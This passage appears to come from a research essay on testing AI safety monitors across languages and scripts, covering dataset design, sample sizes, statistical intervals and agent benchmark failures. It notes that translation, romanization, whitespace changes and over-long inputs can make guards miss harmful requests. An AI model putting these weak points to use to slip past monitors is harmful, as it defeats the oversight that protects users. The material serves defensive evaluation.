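Paired items don't replace text that people wrote in their own language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) concludes that no existing multilingual safety dataset is at once natively written, comparable across languages and unambiguous. A practical compromise is to use paired items to isolate the effect of script, and a smaller set of original messages to check whether the results hold for real writing. Native speakers should type the romanized items as they normally would.

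Translation can also remove the harm from a request. Nawal and colleagues used a language model to check their translations into lower-resource languages, and it classified between 93.6% and 100% of the requests, depending on the language, as having kept their harmful intent. At 93.6%, a monitor that made no mistakes would appear to miss 6.4% of harmful requests. Native speakers should therefore check that each translated request is still harmful, as well as checking its wording.

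Each form also needs hard negatives, preferably written by native speakers instead of translated from English.

Developers then run the monitor with the threshold they use in production and report the miss rate and false-positive rate for every combination of language and script. *SingGuard* points out that a guard can have high overall accuracy and still flag too few non-English prompts. Developers should also report tokens per word with the monitor's own tokenizer and the share of messages that exceed its input limit. If misses are concentrated in truncated messages, raising that limit may help more than new training data.

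Some verdicts change for no good reason, so a test should also measure this noise. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* measured it by changing only the spaces in each request. This changed 4.5% of the verdicts of TS-Guard, a specialized guard, and 12.7% of those of gpt-oss-120b. If converting the script changed 13% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, the script itself would probably explain little of that change.

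Developers need to hold out enough of their data for testing. *HaloGuard 1.0* held out 10% of the data in high-resource languages and up to 70% in the lowest-resource ones. The larger share leaves less data for training in those languages but makes their test results more reliable.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on 300 safe prompts. Its true false-positive rate p may still be above zero. The chance that n safe prompts all pass is

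(1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor's false-alarm rate is p = 1%, the probability that it raises no false alarms on n = 300 safe prompts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At higher rates the probability is even lower, so a test with no false alarms bounds the rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, when a test has no false alarms, the bound is about 3/n. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 false alarms per million safe messages. To bound the rate at 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 safe prompts in each form with no false alarms.

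When a test does find errors, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. If r is the observed error rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[r + z²/(2n) ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Plausible range of the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 false alarms in 300 safe prompts | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| 10 misses in 100 unsafe prompts | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 40 misses in 400 unsafe prompts | 7.4% to 13.3% |
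| 100 misses in 1,000 unsafe prompts | 8.3% to 12.0% |

With 100 unsafe prompts per script, observed miss rates of 10% and 15% could easily come from monitors that are equally good.

Paired items make small differences easier to detect. Suppose a monitor checks 300 unsafe requests in Bengali script and in Latin letters. It misses 40 in both forms, 12 only in Bengali script and 30 only in Latin letters. The miss rates are 17.3% and 23.3%. If these were two unrelated sets of prompts, the difference would not be statistically significant. McNemar's test, which suits paired items, looks only at the requests with different outcomes:

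(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the paired test detects a difference that a test on separate samples of the same size would miss.

Testing many forms raises the chance that at least one will give a misleading result. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1% in every one of 20 forms, a developer needs to test about 600 safe prompts in each form and get no false positives. Testing a single form would take about 300.

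These calculations assume the prompts are independent. Three hundred prompts generated from ten templates provide much less information than 300 written separately. The agent-guard study had 1,220 test steps but only 58 user instructions, and its researchers acknowledge their ranges are probably too narrow as a result. Translating one of those instructions into Turkish raised the share of its steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

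### What developers publish

Some guard developers already publish results by language, as in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026). The Nemotron guard was trained in 12 languages, and the paper reports consistent results even in some languages outside the training data, including Vietnamese and Russian. But a table with one row per language can still hide a failure in romanized text.

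Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) note in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* that multilingual evaluations of frontier models as agents, when developers run them at all, mostly consist of single knowledge questions. They point out that OpenAI reports no multilingual performance in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the document describing its tests of that model. That model is no longer current, and their remark is about general ability, not safeguards.

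Results by script would be especially useful when two products differ mainly in their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable, the general-use version, has additional safeguards for high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If such safeguards worked less well in one script, people who write in it would have weaker protection from the same model.

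### Script errors in strong models

Strong models can be very stable as guards when the language of the user's request changes. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, translating the request into German, French or Turkish changed Claude Sonnet 5's error rates by at most half a percentage point. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five languages tested, including Amharic. But it also gave the same verdicts without the user's request, because the record of the agent's actions contained enough information. Its stability therefore doesn't show that it understands Amharic requests as well as English ones.

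Tasks that require using the text still expose script errors. Caciolai and colleagues translated an agent benchmark into ten languages, with tasks involving apps such as email and calendars. Given three attempts at each task, Claude 4.7 Opus completed 82.7% of tasks at least once in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages.

The researchers looked more closely at that model's failures in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Of 939 scenarios, 88 (9%) had failures related to script. The agent was entirely at fault in 35 of these and mishandled data that mixed scripts in the other 53. Most often, it searched for a name in only one form, such as Chinese characters, when the app had it in Latin letters. In many cases it did this even though it had noticed both forms in its own reasoning. Another language model sorted the failures into these groups, so the counts are approximate.

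The researchers estimate that these errors lowered the completion rate by about 2 percentage points, roughly half the gap between these three languages and languages such as Spanish and Indonesian. The estimate is lower than 9%, probably because one success in three attempts is enough. A monitor that searches an agent's records for a dangerous substance or a known offender could make the same mistake and might have only one attempt.

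The benchmark also shows that fragmentation can matter in long tasks. With a limit of about 131,000 tokens, some open models ran out of space in up to 20% of their attempts in Chinese, 34% in Japanese and 44% in Hindi. The researchers used a larger limit to rescore the attempts that had failed for this reason. A monitor that reads the full record of an agent's work could also run out of space.
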